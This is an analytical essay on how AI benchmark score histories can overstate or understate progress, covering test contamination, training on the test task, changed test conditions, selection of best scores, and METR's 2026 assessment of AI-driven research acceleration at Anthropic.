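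In the more convincing version of the explanation, cheap, automatic checking lets a developer improve a skill quickly, but the developer still has to decide that the skill is worth training. A good test would follow two sets of similar tasks, one with automatic checks and one without, over several generations of models. Comparing existing benchmarks is a poor substitute because, as METR points out, nearly all of them consist of tasks that are cheap to run and score.

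### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the picture

Benchmark makers' choices could make progress look faster in some areas than in others even if models were improving at the same speed everywhere. They tend to write a hard new test when models score near the top of an old one, as happened in mathematics with MATH and then FrontierMath. Scores on the new test start low and have plenty of room to rise. In an area where models still fail at nearly everything, scores on a test would stay near zero for years, as they did on benchmark E for its first two years, and few people would run it.

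METR suspects that this selection makes progress look faster than it is, because researchers may choose areas in which they expect models to improve soon. Burnham describes another selection effect, which exaggerates weaknesses because a benchmark attracts attention when the best models do badly on it. Clock reading became a well-known failure partly because it is so easy for people. A collection of famous benchmarks may therefore contain too many tasks on which scores rose quickly or models failed surprisingly, and too few of the ordinary tasks in between.

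Benchmark labels can also mislead. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) examines benchmarks question by question and finds that they may depend on more than the skill they are meant to measure. One question in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride. To answer it, a model has to avoid assumptions about age and also keep track of who did what. A higher score may therefore reflect better reading rather than less bias. A chart with separate lines for "safety" and "reasoning" could then show the same ability twice.

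Some kinds of work have hardly any benchmark history. Stanford HAI explains that physical tasks are hard to test in a standard way because surroundings and robots vary and there are many acceptable ways to do a job. Ott and colleagues cite their earlier study comparing medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI. The most urgent needs included help with documentation and administrative work, for which no benchmarks existed.

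METR notes that its nine benchmarks barely test the key skills of management and nursing, which it names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. There is no series of frontier scores for such work, so score histories cannot show whether AI progress on it is falling further behind progress on programming or following a few years later.

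## Can scores rise faster than ability does?

Leaked answers, practice on similar questions and easier test conditions can all raise a model's score without making the model more capable. They distort the measured speed of progress only if their effect changes over time:

measured gain = gain from ability + change in the distortion

Suppose the best models improve enough in a year to gain 10 points on a test. If leaked answers add 5 points to the best score at both the start and the end of the year, the measured gain is still 10 points. If they add 2 points at the start and 8 at the end, it is 16. If they add 8 at the start and 2 at the end, perhaps because the test's makers replaced the leaked questions, the measured gain is 4.

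### Leaked answers

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI built in 2024 from 500 software problems in public Python projects. The model reads a description of a fault and must repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. Programmers had already fixed all these faults, and anyone can read their fixes online.

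In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recite the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem given only the problem's ID.

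This proves that answers leaked, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added. The benchmark's faulty problems give a clue. Software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 didn't solve reliably and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

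If no model could pass those 82 problems from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 93.9%, which means the model failed only about 30 problems and passed at least 50 of the 82. Some of the 82 may have been very hard rather than impossible, and a strong model may guess the name that a project's programmers would choose. Memory could also explain these passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one it recalled that a later version of the software had added a parameter that the tests required. However, Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, in which case a model could score 93.9% with little or no help from memory.

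OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. A check by Anthropic suggests that most of the recent gain is real. A program based on Claude compared each model's repairs with the official ones and estimated the probability that the model had memorised them. Anthropic then removed every problem on which the program flagged any of the compared models, which was between 8% and 15% of each of three SWE-bench versions. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13 points, so at least about three-quarters of it remained.

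The check looks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that had memorized only a useful fact, as GPT-5.2 had. Results on less contaminated tests are therefore better evidence. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 24 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Rewriting the questions

Another way to detect memorisation is to change a question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Anthropic tried this on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading charts from scientific papers, after finding most of the test's questions and answers in Claude's training data. It rewrote 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items, whereas their scores should have dropped if they had relied on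 memory.

This makes a large effect from memorisation unlikely. A small one is still possible, because 100 questions are too few to detect a difference of a few points and the new versions may have been slightly easier. The method also needs questions that are easy to vary. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam questions, in its training data, but couldn't rewrite enough of the questions to measure the effect. It left the MMMU-Pro result out of the system card, which is honest but creates a gap in the benchmark's score history.

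Test makers can also keep their questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on puzzle sets it doesn't publish. Secrecy protects against leaks, but developers can still train models on puzzles of the same kind.

### Practice for the test

A school can raise test scores by drilling pupils on past exams, even if nobody has seen the new one. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured a similar effect in language models. They compared 56 models with published weights, some trained before November 2023 and some after, because around then developers began to mix question-and-answer material into the main stage of training. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 19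 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The team then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test. Older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

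Changing the format of the questions also showed that newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. MMLU normally shows the model four options and asks it to pick one. When the team instead checked which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Two other tests normally use the second format, and newer models had no lead on them. When the team rewrote those tests as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

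Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that progress since November 2023 was about six times smaller after the extra training. Dividing the speed of a frontier series by six would be wrong, because the comparison holds computing constant, whereas the leading developers were also using much more of it. The GSM8K result can also be interpreted differently, because 600,000 problems may teach a model real mathematics. If so, older models could have caught up with little extra training, but the newer models' gains were still genuine.

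Practice of this kind inflates the measured speed of progress while developers are adopting it. Once all the leading models have had about as much practice as can help them, it no longer makes scores rise faster, although they stay higher than they would be without it. A new benchmark with an unfamiliar format can start the process again.

Giving models the same training before the test is a good remedy when their weights are published. Outsiders usually can't do this with the leading private models, so they have to rely on new tests or unfamiliar formats for those.

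### Changed test conditions

The best score at the start of a series and the best score at the end often come from different test conditions. Anthropic's results on CharXiv Reasoning show how much this can matter:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% |

The newer model scored 25 points higher than the older one when neither used tools and 14 points higher when both did. Comparing the older model without tools to the newer one with tools would show a 32-point gain, more than either fair comparison.

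Extra attempts can also raise a score without any gain in ability. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task and gets one attempt, it scores 40%. If it gets three independent attempts and needs only one success per task, it scores 78%. The real increase is usually smaller because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

#### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, has the clearest example of a score that depends on the setup. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's model, the model decides which written notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls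 how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort raised the score by 45 points in the standard setup and by almost nothing in the adapted one. A model that loses its reasoning at every step evidently has to redo a lot of work. On the games it solved in both setups, the model used about half as many tokens in the adapted setup.

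Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's figures as quoted by Mowshowitz. The apparent progress from one model to the next therefore depends on which scores an analyst picks:

| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7% (standard) | 70.3% (standard) | +7.6 points |
| 99.9% (adapted) | 100% (adapted) | +0.1 points |
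| 62.7% (standard) | 100% (adapted) | +37.3 points |
| 99.9% (adapted) | 70.3% (standard) | −29.6 points |

Only the first two rows are like-for-like comparisons. The third looks like a breakthrough, and the fourth would look like a halt in a frontier series, which can't go down.

Over a longer period, the mistake is proportionally smaller but still large. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's launch paper. If GPT-6.2 Astra's November score comes from the standard setup, the record rose by about 9 points a month and is now 30 points below the ceiling. If it comes from the adapted setup, the record rose by about 12 points a month and has reached the ceiling. The higher rate almost certainly mixes the two setups, since the launch scores predate ARC Prize's reporting of results in the adapted setup.

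A series compiled from developers' announcements would probably mix scores from the two setups. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That score comes from the adapted setup, but the claim isn't false, because customers can use the features that setup relies on. ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things. The standard one compares models through the same simple interface, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. An analyst can measure speed with either setup by using the same one throughout the series.

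When a setup changes, the safest remedy is to retest the older models. Testing one model in both setups and applying the difference to the rest doesn't work well, because the effect varies. The adapted setup multiplied GPT-6 Astra's score by 1.6 at maximum effort and by 5.6 at low effort. If nobody can repeat the old tests, a label can at least mark the break. ARC Prize now labels and reports both setups, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a notice that the software models use to work on the problems was "significantly upgraded" in February 2026.

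Much of a score can come from the software around the model. Frieder describes a contest entry built on an openly available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the two may have played different games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the score does not reflect the underlying model alone.

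### The luckiest score

A model's score varies between runs of the same test. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview five times on SWE-bench Multimodal, a version of the software test with images. The scores ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% and averaged 59.0%. Reporting only the best run would overstate the model's performance by 2.4 points.

A frontier series does something similar across models. Suppose 50 models are all equally good, with a true score of 60%, and each takes the test once. Luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Anthropic's five runs imply. The expected record rises anyway:

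| Models tested so far | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 50 | 64.5% |

If developers release ten such models in a year, the series will show a gain of about 3 points without any progress.

The bias is much smaller when models really are improving. If each new model is truly 2 points better than the last, even a lucky older model soon has little chance of holding the record, and the record is only about half a point too high on average. That error stays about the same from one model to the next, so it hardly affects the measured speed. Luck matters most when progress has stalled, which is also when analysts most want to know whether a small new record reflects real improvement.

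Averaging several runs reduces the problem. With five runs per model, the spurious gain over ten models falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. Better still, an analyst can retest each new record-holder and use only the second result, because the luck that helped it set the record won't carry over.

In contests with a public and a private leaderboard, public scores routinely rise faster than ability. Entrants can see their public scores while they work, so they can choose the entry that happens to do best, but the final ranking uses different puzzles. According to Faisal, 72.56% was enough to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest. Frieder's best public score was 3 points higher, so if Frieder entered it in the final ranking, the entry presumably lost at least 3 points.

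#### Choosing what to publish

Developers can add to the bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could do this on Arena, the site where people vote on models' answers. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck in the voting moved each rating by about 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high. That's a lot on a leaderboard where the top four developers were within 25 points of one another in March 2026.

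The versions weren't identical, and choosing the best one is also a sensible way to develop a product. The part of the advantage that comes from better answers is real if the company releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private versions and banning the withdrawal of scores. Publishing every result would also let analysts correct for the selection.

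If the latest record is missing from a series, progress seems to have stopped. OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, so a record by one of its models could go unnoticed unless someone else runs the test. Anthropic's comparison table from April 2026 already has a blank where GPT-5.4's score would be.

### When ability rises faster than scores

A test can make a model look weaker than it is by failing to bring out what the model can do, an error evaluators call under-elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an old open problem in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games. Its score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got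 past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra confirm that such settings matter a great deal. Under-elicitation also makes progress look too slow while the poor setup is in use and too fast when someone fixes it, because several months of hidden improvement then appear in a single score.

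Time limits can also hide ability. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. When Anthropic reran the test with corrected tasks and about four times as much time, the score rose to 92.1%. More than half the original failures therefore came from the time limit, the flawed tasks or ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 gained less from the same changes, rising from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the original conditions had understated the newer model's lead as 14 points instead of 17. Models that think for longer are more likely to run out of time, so an old time limit may increasingly hide progress.

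Faulty problems have a similar effect on measured speed near the top of a test. In the six months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. That closed 24% of the distance to 100%, but 69% of the distance to about 84%, the highest possible score if all 82 faulty problems were impossible. The better figure is probably between the two, since Claude Mythos Preview later passed many of the faulty problems. The apparent slowdown in coding ability was therefore at least partly due to a shortage of fair problems left to solve.

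Developers also delay or restrict the release of some models. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card on 7 April. It gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. A frontier series can include the model's scores if it accepts developers' own results, but not if it is limited to generally available models.

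A constant delay between building and releasing models shifts the whole series to later dates without changing the measured speed. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If the delay lengthens from one month to four over a year of development, twelve months of progress take fifteen months to appear, and the measured speed is 20% too low. If companies later shorten the delay, progress will look faster than it is. Outsiders could correct for this if developers published the date each model first reached its score as well as its release date.

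## Has progress sped up, and is AI itself the cause?

To find out whether progress has sped up, an analyst can fit a straight line to a frontier series and then see whether a line with a bend fits clearly better. The date of the bend is the breakpoint. With t for time and k for the breakpoint, the bent line is:

before the breakpoint: score = a + b × t

after the breakpoint: score = a + b × t + c × (t − k)

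The pace is b at first and b + c later. The slope ratio is the later pace divided by the earlier one:

slope ratio = (b + c) / b

Suppose an index rises from 100 to 120 over two years and reaches 138 a year later. The pace rises from 10 to 18 points a year, so the slope ratio is 1.8. The test needs a scale that lasts for years, so analysts mostly apply it to scales that join several benchmarks, such as the ECI, or to the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

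A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a bent line with c = 0. Analysts therefore penalise the bent line for its two extra parameters, the date and size of the bend. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adding a bend counts as an improvement only if it reduces the average squared error by about a third in a series of 12 records, or about a sixth in a series of 40.

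A one-time jump in scores can look like a steeper slope. The invented index would also have reached 138 if it had jumped by 8 points at the breakpoint and then kept rising at 10 points a year. After one more year it would reach 148 if it had jumped, or 156 if the slope had steepened, but nobody can tell which happened until later models arrive. A jump may come from one unusually large model, whereas a steeper slope means that progress stays faster.

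### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues tried this test on simulated histories in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. It detected the doublings within two to three months, but false alarms averaged 38%.

If progress on the public ECI doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. Scores are noisy, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a recent record-holder, extends about 3 points in each direction. A real doubling would therefore soon be visible, but a single score that is high by chance could look much the same.

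In the real data, the method found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI's public index showed a similar change, from about 8 points a year before the break to about 15 after. The earlier figure is less reliable because it depends on few models. If the true early pace were 10 points a year, the ratio would be 1.5.

Reasoning models could explain the speedup even though the fitted breakpoint is April 2024 and OpenAI released the first of them that September. A fit that allows only a change in slope will date the change too early if scores also jumped. With slopes of 8 and 15 points per year, a 3-point jump in September would move the fitted breakpoint back by 3 / (15 − 8) years, or about five months, to April.

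Epoch AI looked at the question more broadly in April 2026 and found this combination of a jump and a steeper slope. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the programming test WeirdML V2.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line with at most one bend, and one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards in different ways, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. Fitting the noise in old scores doesn't help a flexible curve in this test, because the errors are measured only on new scores.

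Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across them was the pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. It also can't say which part of the change mattered most, because developers were giving models more computing power to answer with, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning within the same few months.

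A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on the skill WeirdML tests, which is writing code in few attempts without tools. Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so its statistical test could easily have missed a change in pace.

The three positive results are not fully independent. FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily and developers have deliberately worked to improve performance. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is therefore strong in mathematics and programming, but a similar speedup in most other work remains unproven.

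### One model, many slope ratios

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which covers models it hasn't released. Its scores aren't interchangeable with Epoch's. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the public index, but *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gives its AECI score as 179.4. The slope ratio can still be compared between the two indexes, because it stays the same if every score shifts by the same number of points or every slope is multiplied by the same factor.

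In April 2026, Anthropic used AECI to check whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

The range is so wide because so little time had passed. Anthropic's earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February, had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. If the last segment starts on the old trend in February, the index rose 8.1 points in two months, made up of the 2.3 points expected from the trend and the 5.8 above it. That is a pace of 48 points a year and a slope ratio of 3.6.

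An error of 2 points in the model's score would have a large effect on this ratio, but a much smaller one if the last segment were a year long:

| Length of the last segment | Score 2 points lower | Measured score | Score 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| One year | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The longer segment is less sensitive to error. It also gives a much lower ratio for the same 5.8-point lead, because it spreads the lead over more time. Moving the breakpoint back makes the estimate steadier but may include months when progress was still at the old pace.

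The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 1 point above the old trend line, which some readers took as a sign that nothing lasting had changed. The score didn't affect Anthropic's slope ratio because it wasn't a record. This is a weakness of the method, since a model that returns to the old trend is evidence about whether progress has sped up.

Claude Opus 4.7 may also have been the wrong comparison. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, its high score could come mostly from its size, and later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models do especially well on the company's internal benchmarks, which would inflate their AECI scores.

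Anthropic attributed the jump to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the models of the time, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by andsoitis. It also estimated that AI was speeding up its research as a whole by "well short of" a factor of two, as METR (2026) noted in July. The explanation is plausible because the models available while Anthropic was developing Claude Mythos Preview were weaker than that model. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account of which advances mattered and who made them.

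### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn there were more models to measure, and METR, an outside group, had seen Anthropic's internal data. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

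Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, all of which compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then:

| Basis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

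A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at the earlier pace. METR limits this to well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. News reports tended to leave out this limit. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

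The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the scores about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. As on any joined scale, the assumed curve matters a great deal for the newest models, which score near the top of many tests.

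#### A jump or a steeper slope?

The internal models are METR's main evidence that the change is more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could mean that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated the internal models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts them on a timeline with released models.

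A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. With a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. These fits are informal, but they suggest that allowing for a jump lowers METR's figure without removing the acceleration.

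The chart also shows that the measured pace depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos-class models, dprkay's recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos-class models rise by 27 to 29 points a year. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate for long. Part of their rise may be catching up, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. A slope that includes catching up will overstate how fast the best models are improving.

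In Lifland's December figures, an internal Anthropic model has an AECI score of 186.3, about 7 points above Claude Fable 5.2. At METR's recent pace of about 29 points a year, that is a three-month lead. One reader of Lifland's post calculated that the model was on trend, so by this measure the faster pace had continued but not increased further.

#### Why the figure for all developers is lower

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case its models' scores may track real progress better.

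*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a different explanation. When the best scores across all developers began rising faster in 2024, most of the change came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled as it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, an increase visible even in the public ECI. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the best overall scores never rose four times as fast as they had before 2024. On this view, METR may have measured the effect of Anthropic making the same change in training methods a year after OpenAI.

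A combined trend can speed up even if no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total. In the same way, a frontier series speeds up when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

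The public index gives only weak support for a second acceleration across the industry, because most of the apparent acceleration depends on one model, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The record rose by 12.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. It then rose by 18.9 points in the eleven months to Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 21 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier pace. If the calculation ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 instead, the later pace is 15 points a year, or 1.2 times the earlier one.

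#### What Anthropic redacted

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the removed evidence as key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

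Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is reasonable, since a list of what had sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to any competitor. But a company that must take burdensome precautions once it passes a threshold also has an interest in how the evidence about that threshold looks.

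Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR relies on companies for access, and it criticised redactions even though it acknowledges that doing so could reduce that access.

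### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase above the old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. With the all-developer ratio of 1.4, the same share would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.3 times its earlier level.

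The 80% is a subjective estimate based partly on evidence that isn't public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

This account and nostalgebraist's both allow that something other than AI may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but they differ over what has kept the pace up since then. Anthropic had already released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires the company to have greatly expanded its training of models to reason this way only several months later. That is possible, and METR's access to internal training data should have let it judge, but the relevant parts are redacted.

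Hiring is another possible cause, though even researchers at Anthropic disagree about the explanation. Of the eleven whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

#### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Another way to judge AI's role is to work out how much it would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress, then check whether it helps that much. Cotra (2026) does this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

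The calculation starts from the fact that models improve both because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the increase. With s for the share of past progress that came from computing power, the pace of finding better methods has to rise by a factor of:

x = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

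A share of one third gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3, which matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3.

Finding better methods also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by a factor of x² to make discovery x times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra takes x to be between 2 and 3, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

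Faster research then uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of very roughly 10.

Anthropic's staff reported something close to that in informal polls on the company's chat system. Their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since people voted with emoji and it is hard to judge how long work would have taken without AI. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and counting a missing answer as a "no".

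The result of 10 also depends heavily on the assumptions. In its July post, METR guessed that a speed-up of about 3.5 would be enough to double overall progress. The two estimates are compatible if labour matters more than Cotra assumes. Giving labour an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5 reduces the speed-up needed for x = 2.5 from 6.3 to 3.4. So the main disagreement is about how often researchers have to wait for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This suggests that labour had been a constraint, at least for that kind of work.

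#### Does OpenAI show the same effect?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should also be speeding up competitors with similar models. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data from November count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, and code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

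This is a fair objection to treating more code as more research, but it is weaker as an argument about progress. A shortage of computing power could hold the number of experiments steady while AI helps researchers choose better ones or learn more from each. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026, although delayed scaling may explain part of that. OpenAI and Anthropic may also be limited by different things. OpenAI's figures make it less likely that AI assistance automatically doubles the pace of progress wherever researchers have it, but they are little evidence of whether it has done so at Anthropic.

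METR also found that AI at Anthropic was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. For now, the claim is that AI helps people do research faster.

### Doubling as a safety threshold

The slope ratio matters beyond forecasting because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other resources.

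A threshold of this kind fills a gap in earlier policies. In its May review, METR complained that Anthropic, in arguing that risk was low, considered only full automation of research and overlooked the danger from a large acceleration before that point. For example, a company could make two years of progress in one while people still approved every experiment.

Anthropic and METR have disagreed about whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not, it believed, doubling its speed. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible.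 Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

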